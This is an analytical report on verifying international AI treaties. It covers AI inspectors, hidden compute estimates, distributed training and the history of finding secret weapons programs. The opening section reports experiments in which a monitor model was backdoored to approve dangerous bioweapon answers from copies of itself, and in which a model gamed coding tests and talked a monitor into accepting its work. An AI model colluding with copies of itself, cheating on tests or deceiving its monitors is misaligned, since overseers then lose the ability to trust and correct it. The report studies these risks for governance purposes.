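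Both sides would therefore fear a hidden loyalty. An American-built inspector might overlook American violations or exaggerate Chinese ones, and a Chinese-built inspector might do the reverse. An employee or a foreign intelligence service could also tamper with the training without the knowledge of the government that supplied the model. FAR.AI has built a small-scale example, a monitor that judges nearly all answers accurately but always approves dangerous answers about biological weapons when they come from a copy of itself. The monitor recognizes its own answers without any label.

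Ordinary testing would probably miss such a flaw. If the loyalty affects one case in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Using a weaker inspector that is easier to trust might also make the inspector easier to fool. In another FAR.AI experiment, a model cheated on programming problems and persuaded a small monitor to accept its solutions, even after the researchers had warned the monitor about that kind of cheating.

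Governments could reduce the danger by each supplying an AI inspector to review the same material. If each inspector independently misses 10% of violations, both will miss only 1%. But if each overlooks its own side's violations, every accusation will come from the rival's AI, and the accused government will call it biased. The inspectors would then be most useful for directing people where to look. Replaying the computation or counting the chips could settle the dispute without relying on either model.

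### AI that refuses to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a related approach, in which a government's AI agents carry out its instructions except where these would violate a particular treaty. An AI research agent built this way would refuse to help with an unauthorized run. If such agents did most of a country's AI research, other governments might need less intrusive monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of research and substantial effort. For future systems it could be extremely difficult, much like alignment in general. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring AI systems that work as engineers to report violations, making them "AI whistleblowers". A violator could remove this behavior or train a model without it, but that would involve more people who might disclose the violation. Other governments would still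 need to check which models a state is running, so treaty-following AI makes inspections more effective but does not replace them.

### AI also helps the side that hides

A violator can use AI too. Allison and Herzog model the contest between hiding a nuclear weapons program and detecting one, with an index for each ability. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20. Commercial AI and other technology then smoothly raise the ability to hide towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have usually upgraded it only after a crisis. In the basic version, states make a secret attempt once every 20 years on average. The table gives the expected number of attempts that escape detection over ten years.

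| How fast the ability to hide doubles at first | Ordinary improvements in detection | Large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Every 7 months, with more states tempted to try | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment nearly eliminates the risk when AI progresses slowly, but hardly affects it when AI progresses fast and the number of attempts stays the same. In the fast scenario, the ability to hide reaches about 105 after three years, while improved detection reaches only 72. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and they chose many of its numbers for plausibility. The figures also don't apply to covert AI projects, which require chips rather than the uranium or plutonium needed for nuclear weapons.

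The assumption that matters most is that detection improves in jumps while concealment improves continuously. Using aligned AI is partly an attempt to end that asymmetry by giving inspectors each new system as soon as it is safe. If the coalition's AI stays well ahead of the violator's, detection might keep pace. But a violator can use a new model on the day it gets one, while promising detection software, as Allison and Herzog note, can sit unused for years because of worries about sovereignty, commercial secrets and validation. Even Euratom's tool, which only reviews video at cooperating plants, went through lengthy testing before inspectors adopted it.

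In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, if better hiding cut the detection rate from 90% to 45%, the chance that a flagged site was in violation would fall from 8% to about 4%. If the violator instead made compliant sites look suspicious, and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, inspectors would have 51 sites to visit, each with a less than 2% chance of being in violation.

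## Estimates of how much compute could be hidden

The harm a missed project could do depends largely on how many chips it has. The AI Futures Project and MIRI have both published estimates of how many chips a determined government could keep out of an agreement. Both expect the hidden share to be small, but 1% of the world's compute in 2029 would be enormous by present standards.

### The estimate in Plan A

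The most detailed model is in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July. Most people call it by its subtitle, Plan A. Its six authors include Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who also worked on the proposals for compute disclosures. The scenario describes year by year how the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

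The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and predicts only its consequences. It wrote the proposal as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals become implausible when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In the story, the American government acts wisely throughout, but other countries cheat when they have a reason to, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the text.

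The estimate starts with production records. Few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors from both countries would watch the factories and let them supply only licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten reports the proposal's estimate that this process would find 98.5% of existing chips.

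A government that planned to cheat would probably divert chips before the counting began. The AI Futures Project considers a competent Chinese effort that starts one year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. It estimates that this effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies in that range. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion under the project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions. American officials might still have strong suspicions that they could not prove.

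The median estimate is that about 1.5 million H100-equivalents could be hidden, before accounting for the chance that spies, informants or inspectors find the project in the following years. The authors think such detection is very likely, though they are less sure of this if better tools such as lie detectors never arrive.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval therefore runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total. The covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25%, which is well inside the interval but a third of the median. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten treats as missing would be 3 million, slightly above the top of the interval.

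Astral Codex Ten also describes the missing 1.5% as a share of China's own chips, but the estimated interval refers to the world's compute. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, 1.5% of its stock would be only 300,000 H100-equivalents. To hide 1.5 million, China would have to conceal 7.5% of its stock, which its own officials and suppliers would find much harder to overlook.

Smuggling provides a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. That is close to the amount Plan A expects a state could hide. Smugglers had an easier task, because they only had to get past export officials and did not have to hide working chips from inspectors inside China. But the comparison shows that a large country can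 divert half a million chips.

### How far a covert project would get

A project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that begins when AI systems do AI research) by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because compute is only one input to research, and a project with few chips can save them for its most promising ideas.

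If every further tenfold cut in compute also slows a project sixfold, a project with 1/*R* of the compute is 6^(log₁₀ *R*) times slower. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 has 1/200 of that, so it is about 62 times slower. If the whole world's research compute could complete an intelligence explosion in six months, the covert project would need about 31 years.

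The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of hidden compute and for both ends of the interval.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Years needed if a tenfold cut slows progress 3.5 times | 6 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 63 | 137 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 9 | 31 | 60 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 5 | 13 | 22 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.5 | 8 | 13 |

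Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate as somewhat more than a decade. Most results in the table are consistent with this, but they range from 3.5 to 137 years, and the six months are only an assumption. The calculation also extrapolates from an estimate for a tenfold cut to cuts of up to 500-fold. It is better suited to comparing policies than to predicting a date. For example, if better records reduced the hidden stock from 1.5 million to 750,000, the time in the middle column would rise from 13 years to about 22.

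The result also depends on what the covert project is compared with. Compared with one company that has 10 million H100-equivalents, a project with 500,000 would be only about ten times slower. The whole world is a fairer comparison in Plan A because companies have to publish their research and can build on each other's results. Covert projects can use the published research too, so the authors want permitted progress to come mostly from additional chips and as little as possible from better algorithms.

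These estimates concern how soon a covert project could overtake everyone else. Training one powerful model is much easier. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, a project could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in six days, and more than 60 in a year. An agreement meant to stop anyone from secretly training models of that size would therefore require finding far more of the hidden chips than one meant to prevent a secret intelligence explosion.

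### What gives a large site away

Half a million H100s would draw about 700 megawatts with their servers and cooling, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but even a third of that power would supply about 170,000 American homes. A site of this size needs a substation and high-voltage lines, or its own generators and a supply of fuel. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, and the builders have to buy transformers and network equipment from suppliers who keep records.

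The site also needs researchers. Top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development, according to a post by a MIRI researcher. The researcher guesses that without the top 500, progress in algorithms would fall to a third of its current rate. Other governments could notice if many of these people left their jobs and stopped publishing.

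Hardware failures increase the number of staff a project needs. While Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a project with 500,000 chips would have a failure every six minutes, and its technicians would need a steady supply of spare parts.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. An aluminum smelter also uses hundreds of megawatts, and an ordinary data center looks much like an AI data center. A group of 16 H100s draws only about 22 kilowatts, no more than 17 homes use, which is too little to detect from orbit.

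Analysts therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, which pass through only a few places before they can be dispersed. The MIRI researcher points out that only two or three plants probably support the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need. Inspectors could count components at each stage of production, which works wherever the chips go next, and check that factories destroy the defective ones.

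Counting chips can't establish what happened to those sold before the count began. Even a 1% error in the records for 200 million H100-equivalents would leave a gap of 2 million, which is larger than the median covert project in Plan A. China is also building its own chip supply chain, and someone could collect gaming processors, although the researcher thinks inspectors would probably notice.

The researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty, but says that nobody knows. The top of this range equals the hidden stock in the Plan A story. An earlier agreement would leave fewer chips to lose track of.

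Unmonitored chips also wear out. If 10% failed each year and the project could not replace them, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 174,000 in ten years. The researcher knows of no good estimate of the real failure rate. A high rate would help inspectors over time, as long as the production of new chips stays under control.

### Many small sites

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require the owner of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register it. MIRI wanted a registration threshold that ordinary people would never cross by accident but that would still keep dangerous training out of unregistered clusters. A single cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 operations and about 500 years for 10^26.

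Someone could get around this by spreading a run across many small clusters. The draft forbids that by treating chips that work together over a network as a single cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that an inspector who found one small cluster would have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger project. The draft's definition also covers chips connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, far faster than most connections outside data centers. Its designers relied on developers' view that slower connections were impractical for training.

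That has become less true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that new methods reduce communication between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more. One of them is DiLoCo, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested against bandwidth limits.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, MIRI, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate what such a project would cost. It assumes ordinary internet connections, sites below the 16-H100 threshold and up to two years of training. The last column of the table gives the size of the normal, efficient run that would produce an equally good model.

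| Operations in the distributed run | Small sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (limit in MIRI's draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (threshold in California's law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A modest company or a criminal group could afford the smallest run. Large runs are very wasteful because each site's limited memory forces the project to train a model that is too small for the compute it uses. At 10^26 operations, the project spends $3.8 billion on a model as good as one from a normal run with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI attributes about that much compute to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better methods would produce a better model than GPT-4 from the same compute. Still, these figures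 support the claim that distributed training can exceed the legal thresholds better than they support Rahman's conclusion that it can match current frontier models.

Rahman replies that the adjustment is too harsh on moderately undersized models, which developers often choose because they are cheaper to run. But the model in the largest run is not moderately undersized, since it gets 51 times as much training as would be optimal for its size.

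The two-year limit also depends on the treaty. At today's pace, a developer planning to train for more than about four and a half months would do better to start later with newer chips, better algorithms and a larger budget. If a treaty slowed all three, a longer run would make sense. Rahman assumes that hardware would then improve by 6% a year and software by 50% a year, and that investment would grow by 3% a year, which gives a limit of 740 days. A longer run also gives informants and intelligence services more time to expose it, but Rahman finds that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin.

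The figures at the top of the table rest on firmer evidence than those at the bottom. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half as many as the smallest run in the table and less than a two-hundredth as many as the largest. Rahman took the main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many. He usually chose pessimistic values, but he assumed that all sites finish their work on time and that the project has tens of trillions of words or parts of words to train on, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

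MIRI responded by revising the definition so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the original rule a small site could hold a much larger model than expected from its computing power. According to MIRI, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites under the revised rule.

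The number of sites matters more than the cost, which a large state could easily pay. Under the new rule, a run of 10^26 operations would need more than 20,000 sites. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being exposed, the chance that all of them stay hidden falls from 62% to about 10%. Technicians would have to visit sites all over the country for repairs, and any technician might talk. But exposing one site ends the project only if investigators can trace the others from it. MIRI thinks inspections might find such links.

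Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because the volumes are small and encryption hides the content, and he considers limits on ordinary broadband politically unacceptable. He thinks chip tracking, whistleblower rewards and conventional intelligence work would be much more effective. Chip tracking works especially well because a distributed run is less efficient and so needs more chips. At 10^25 operations, a distributed run costs about three times as much as a run in one place. An AI analyst would also be more useful for comparing chip records than for searching network traffic.

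### Disputed assumptions

Larsen and his co-authors disagreed about covert projects while writing Plan A, and he says they are still very uncertain. Most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. They also have to assume that a covert project cannot steal a permitted model's weights, since that would save it most of the work. In the scenario, the participating countries become confident in their protections by January 2030. Larsen accepts that this could take longer, but the plan depends on the countries eventually reaching agreement. A covert project might also learn from a permitted model by training on its answers, and Larsen's team wants better ways to limit how much it could gain.

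A more basic objection, raised by a reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is that researchers will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, finding 98.5% of the world's chips would give little protection. Another reader replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute.

The MIRI researcher cites early work that seems to conflict with this. It found that companies and universities developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Both claims could be true, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still benefit only those with many chips. In that case, a covert project could keep up with research but would have trouble using it. The researcher adds that many ideas need testing at large scale before anyone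 can rely on them.

Other critics agree that hardware is easier to control than algorithms and conclude that governments should go much further. One proposes destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. An author of the criticized plan replies that this could make a small covert project more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage while others legally run far more powerful AI, but it might give a large advantage in a world that has given up large-scale computing. The critic responds that the owner would then also lack the robots and large data centers needed to turn a clever AI into military power. The author admits that the answer isn't obvious.

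Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The scenario's own authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. This limits when their estimate of hidden compute applies, but doesn't make it wrong. The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% assumes competent American enforcement and only one year of diversion. If negotiations lasted three years, a government that expected a deal would have three times as long to prepare.

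Tom Davidson, another critic, worries more about legal compute than hidden compute. Plan A lets the legal stock keep growing but restricts how companies use it. If those restrictions broke down, the owners of the compute could quickly redirect it to AI research. In the scenario's first year, 1% of the world's compute is already 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the authors expect a covert project to have.

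## The record of arms control in finding secret weapons programs

The AI Futures Project expects spies, informants or inspectors to expose most covert AI projects in time. Governments have searched for secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs for more than half a century, and their record is a rough check on that expectation. Inspectors have done well at declared sites but have been bad at finding undeclared ones. Most secret programs were discovered through a defector, a spy or a war.

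### Eight secret programs and a false alarm

The dates in the table are approximate, and some intelligence services had suspicions long before they had firm evidence.

| Program | Secret work began | Outsiders had firm evidence | Lag in years | What gave it away | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Defeat in the Gulf War, then inspections | Inspectors dismantled the program |
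| North Korea, plutonium | By 1990 | 1992 | 2 | Laboratory analysis of samples | A deal in 1994, withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Spies in the supply network, a seized cargo | Libya gave up the program |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exile group's announcement | Inspections, sanctions, a deal in 2015 |
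| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2–3 | Western intelligence | More sanctions, limits under the 2015 deal, American bombing in 2025 |
| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs that Israel obtained | Israel bombed the reactor |
| South Africa, nuclear | 1974 | 1993 | 19 | The president's own announcement | South Africa had already dismantled its bombs |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat (biological) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector | Private protests, a public admission in 1992 |
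| Iraq in 2003 (false alarm) | No active program | Governments alleged one in 2002 | – | Misread purchases, false informants | Invasion |

The median lag for the eight real programs is about seven years. South Africa and the Soviet Union had finished weapons by the time outsiders could be sure. The other states were still building plants or collecting material, because nuclear weapons take a long time to make.

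A detection lag of seven years might also be tolerable for a covert AI project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which by the earlier calculation would need about 13 years to get through an intelligence explosion. But detection that slow would be useless against a single forbidden training run, which such a project could finish within days. Enforcing a cap on individual runs therefore requires finding the data center while workers are still building it.

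### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites every year. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered a secret weapons program. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, may have cost $5–10 billion, and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The annual inspections had left it "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

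Iraq had done much of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center inspectors already knew well. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq could not have done most of it there if inspectors had had wider powers. Before the war, the press had speculated about secret work, but the agency had no hard information, and national governments held what little there was, according to an IAEA account of the first inspections.

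The program stayed secret for about ten years even though 27,000 people worked on it. If each of them had independently had a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure in any given year would have been 93%. Most workers probably knew little beyond their own task, and all of them lived in a police state. Estimates that treat each employee of a covert project as a separate chance of a leak are therefore likely to overstate the chance of exposure in a dictatorship.

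Iraq continued to conceal its nuclear weapons program after its defeat in 1991. That July its foreign minister described a "peaceful nuclear programme" to the UN, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war. In October Iraq admitted that a site called Al Atheer had also been used for work on the weapon itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq released much more information after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen its weapons programs, left the country in August 1995. Inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but it took four years and Kamel's defection for them to learn this much.

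In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration within months. The government submitted its first report on May 4, 1992, and told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams, and they took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. Separated plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can date the separation. The analysis pointed to several rounds of separation, according to a United Nations account, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium.

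The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea's missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) put the total at possibly 6 to 13 kilograms, at least 60 times the declared amount. The IAEA assumes that a bomb requires about 8 kilograms. Inspectors detected the violation early, but other governments still failed to stop the program.

Plutonium carries a physical record that its owner cannot rewrite, but a chip's memory can be erased by its operator. An inspector then cannot tell from the chip whether it was used to train a forbidden model last year. Inspectors would have to create a record in advance, for example with network taps, and they cannot do that at a site they don't know about.

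### Libya, Iran and Syria

Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted on its way to Libya. Libya, which was already in secret talks with the two governments, renounced its program that December. The case is encouraging for chip tracking because Libya depended on foreign suppliers that outsiders could watch.

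Iran's two plants were discovered before they were finished. An exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first saw it the following February. Western intelligence services found Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain. Iran then reported Fordow to the IAEA, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered, and a few days later, in September 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly.

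Iran argued in both cases that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA rejected this argument for Fordow because Iran had accepted an earlier deadline in 2003. Under the old rule, however, a state could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant in secret. An AI treaty would likewise have to specify whether an owner must report a data center when construction starts or when the chips arrive.

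Syria disguised its reactor at Al Kibar as an ordinary building. Israel bombed it in September 2007, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria's contradictory explanations helped to expose it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes Syria's large purchases of barite, a mineral that can block radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing. An AI system that compares records could quickly detect such contradictions. Syria has had a new government since December 2024, and the EU (2026) has welcomed its help with inspections at several locations.

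### South Africa and the Soviet Union

South Africa joined the NPT only in 1991, so inspectors had no right to look for its bombs while it was building them. Its program therefore shows how well intelligence services could detect secret weapons work without inspections. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and several governments pressured South Africa into abandoning it. But outsiders had no confirmation of the bombs until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six and dismantled them.

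The Soviet biological program is a closer match for covert AI work. Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, employed tens of thousands of people, and most of its equipment had legitimate uses. The Soviet Union expanded the program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

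Chemical weapons inspectors also depend heavily on declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, but in 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin, according to UN and treaty investigators. The convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but none did in its first 25 years, possibly because governments found it too provocative.

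### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear program by the time they left in December 1998, according to a January 2003 IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Nobody inspected the country for the next four years. American and British officials came to believe that Iraq had resumed its weapons work, partly because it had bought aluminum tubes that they thought were for enriching uranium. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and the IAEA reported in early March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began later that month. American investigators then searched the country and found that the nuclear program had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no significant stockpiles of other banned weapons.

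The inspectors got the nuclear question right, but a finding of no violations reassures only people who trust the search. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is cheating, and inspectors who would detect cheating 80% of the time find nothing. The chance of cheating falls to 17%, which may still alarm a government that thinks cheating would be disastrous. The inspectors would need to detect cheating 99% of the time to bring that chance down to 1%. An AI inspector would have the same difficulty reassuring other governments about a country that has lied before.

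### From declared material to the Additional Protocol

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification to see what it implies for AI. He found that the IAEA's original system repeatedly missed secret facilities in countries it was inspecting, including Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Its record at declared sites was excellent. In about 50 years, no state had tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these inspections, and states that wanted a bomb built undeclared facilities instead.

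The system had this gap because negotiators designed it to check declared material. Baker lists the reasons that experts give:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them.
- They thought that most countries could not build all the necessary facilities on their own.
- They considered wider access for inspectors politically unacceptable.
- They saw no good method for finding undeclared sites.

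Current AI proposals similarly rely on intelligence agencies to find what chip records miss, and on there being few companies that can make advanced chips. The nuclear negotiators assumed that enriching uranium was technically difficult, which was reasonable at the time but became less true as more countries learned to do it.

The discovery in Iraq and events in North Korea and South Africa led governments to change the system, according to the nonprofit NTI. On May 15, 1997, the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that supplement the original ones. The Arms Control Association describes the change as a move from counting known material to building a full picture of a country's nuclear activities, including its imports and exports. States must also report research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places,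 often with 24 hours' notice, to resolve a question, and can wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past work.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 148 countries had signed it by October 2017, 20 years after its adoption. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment plant or reactor while it applied the Protocol, but he considers the system nearly untested against such attempts. Iran, for example, stopped applying the Protocol in early 2006, around the time it began work on its secret enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran applied the Protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and inspectors then found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. Iran struggled to explain the particles.

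Even with the Protocol, the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden facilities. Baker concludes that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, and that the IAEA's role is to investigate them in a way other countries will find credible. The IAEA is also slow to rule out secret work. In 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements in force.

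An inspectorate that used AI to find its own leads would depend less on what the great powers choose to share. But the Protocol's main contribution was the legal right to follow up a lead.

### Inspection in Iran in late 2026

Inspectors can quickly lose track of material they once knew well, as happened in Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had recorded 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They have not been able to verify it since the bombing. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November that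 the agency had been without continuity of knowledge about the stockpile for a year and a half.

Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities in 2025, but in the quarter before the November meeting they inspected only the Bushehr power plant. They have never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

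An interim agreement between the United States and Iran raised hopes for inspections in June 2026. The IAEA's director general signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could do so only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By November Iran was refusing to discuss inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Iran also insisted that the agency keep its information confidential, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program.

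The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but it also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium, the material that matters most. An aligned AI could analyze satellite pictures of the bombed sites, but it could not measure how much uranium is inside a tunnel. Strikes on AI projects would probably also make those projects harder to monitor.

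### Missile treaties and test bans

The Soviet Union and the United States monitored each other's missiles with more success. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and the later START treaties on long-range weapons added on-site inspections. At a few former missile assembly plants, about 30 resident monitors watched the perimeter and examined large objects that left through the gates. This is a useful precedent for Plan A's proposal to place inspectors at chip factories.

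Across the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. Missiles are large, and developing a new one takes flight tests that radar can follow, whereas a developer can test an AI model indoors.

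Nuclear tests are even easier to detect. An international network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for explosions and samples the air, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A possible test over the ocean in 1979 remains unexplained, but it predates the network.

The test-ban record looks good partly because governments first banned what they could check. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by technical calculation. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the largest training runs, which would make it easier to verify but less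 protective.

At a research event in 2026, two teams analyzed a Uppsala University database of arms control agreements that helps explain who gets to inspect. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, and international bodies handled the rest.

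International bodies also made more use of challenge inspections, which are triggered by a suspicion. These made up 9 of their roughly 21 mechanisms, compared with 4 of the about 78 in which states inspected each other. If a bilateral agreement between the United States and China followed this pattern, it would have few ways to follow up a suspicion about an undeclared site. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

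In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the same agreements from 0 to 100 on how strict their verification was. START I received 59, its successor New START 57, the INF Treaty 54, the 2015 Iran deal 49 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure the rules, not how well the rules worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political conditions, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. Those conditions did not last, as the United States left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, and the two sides failed to renew New START.

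### Programs that nobody found

All the lags in the table come from programs that outsiders eventually discovered. If 20 secret programs each had a 10% chance of exposure every year, outsiders would find about 13 of them within ten years, with an average lag of less than five years. The true average for all 20 would be ten years, but nobody could calculate it without knowing about the other seven.

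Baker gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain unknown. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so most states that built one said so. New leaders also tend to reveal their predecessors' secrets. The first reason applies less to AI, because a government could use a secret advanced model to plan operations, find software flaws or design weapons without revealing where the ideas came from. Covert AI projects may therefore stay hidden more often than covert nuclear programs have.

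The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out programs that were deterred. Some leaders presumably never started one because they expected to get caught. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the NPT, a small share of a membership that includes nearly every country. Inspections explain only part of this, since many of the other members had alliances or didn't want a bomb.

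### How far the nuclear analogy goes

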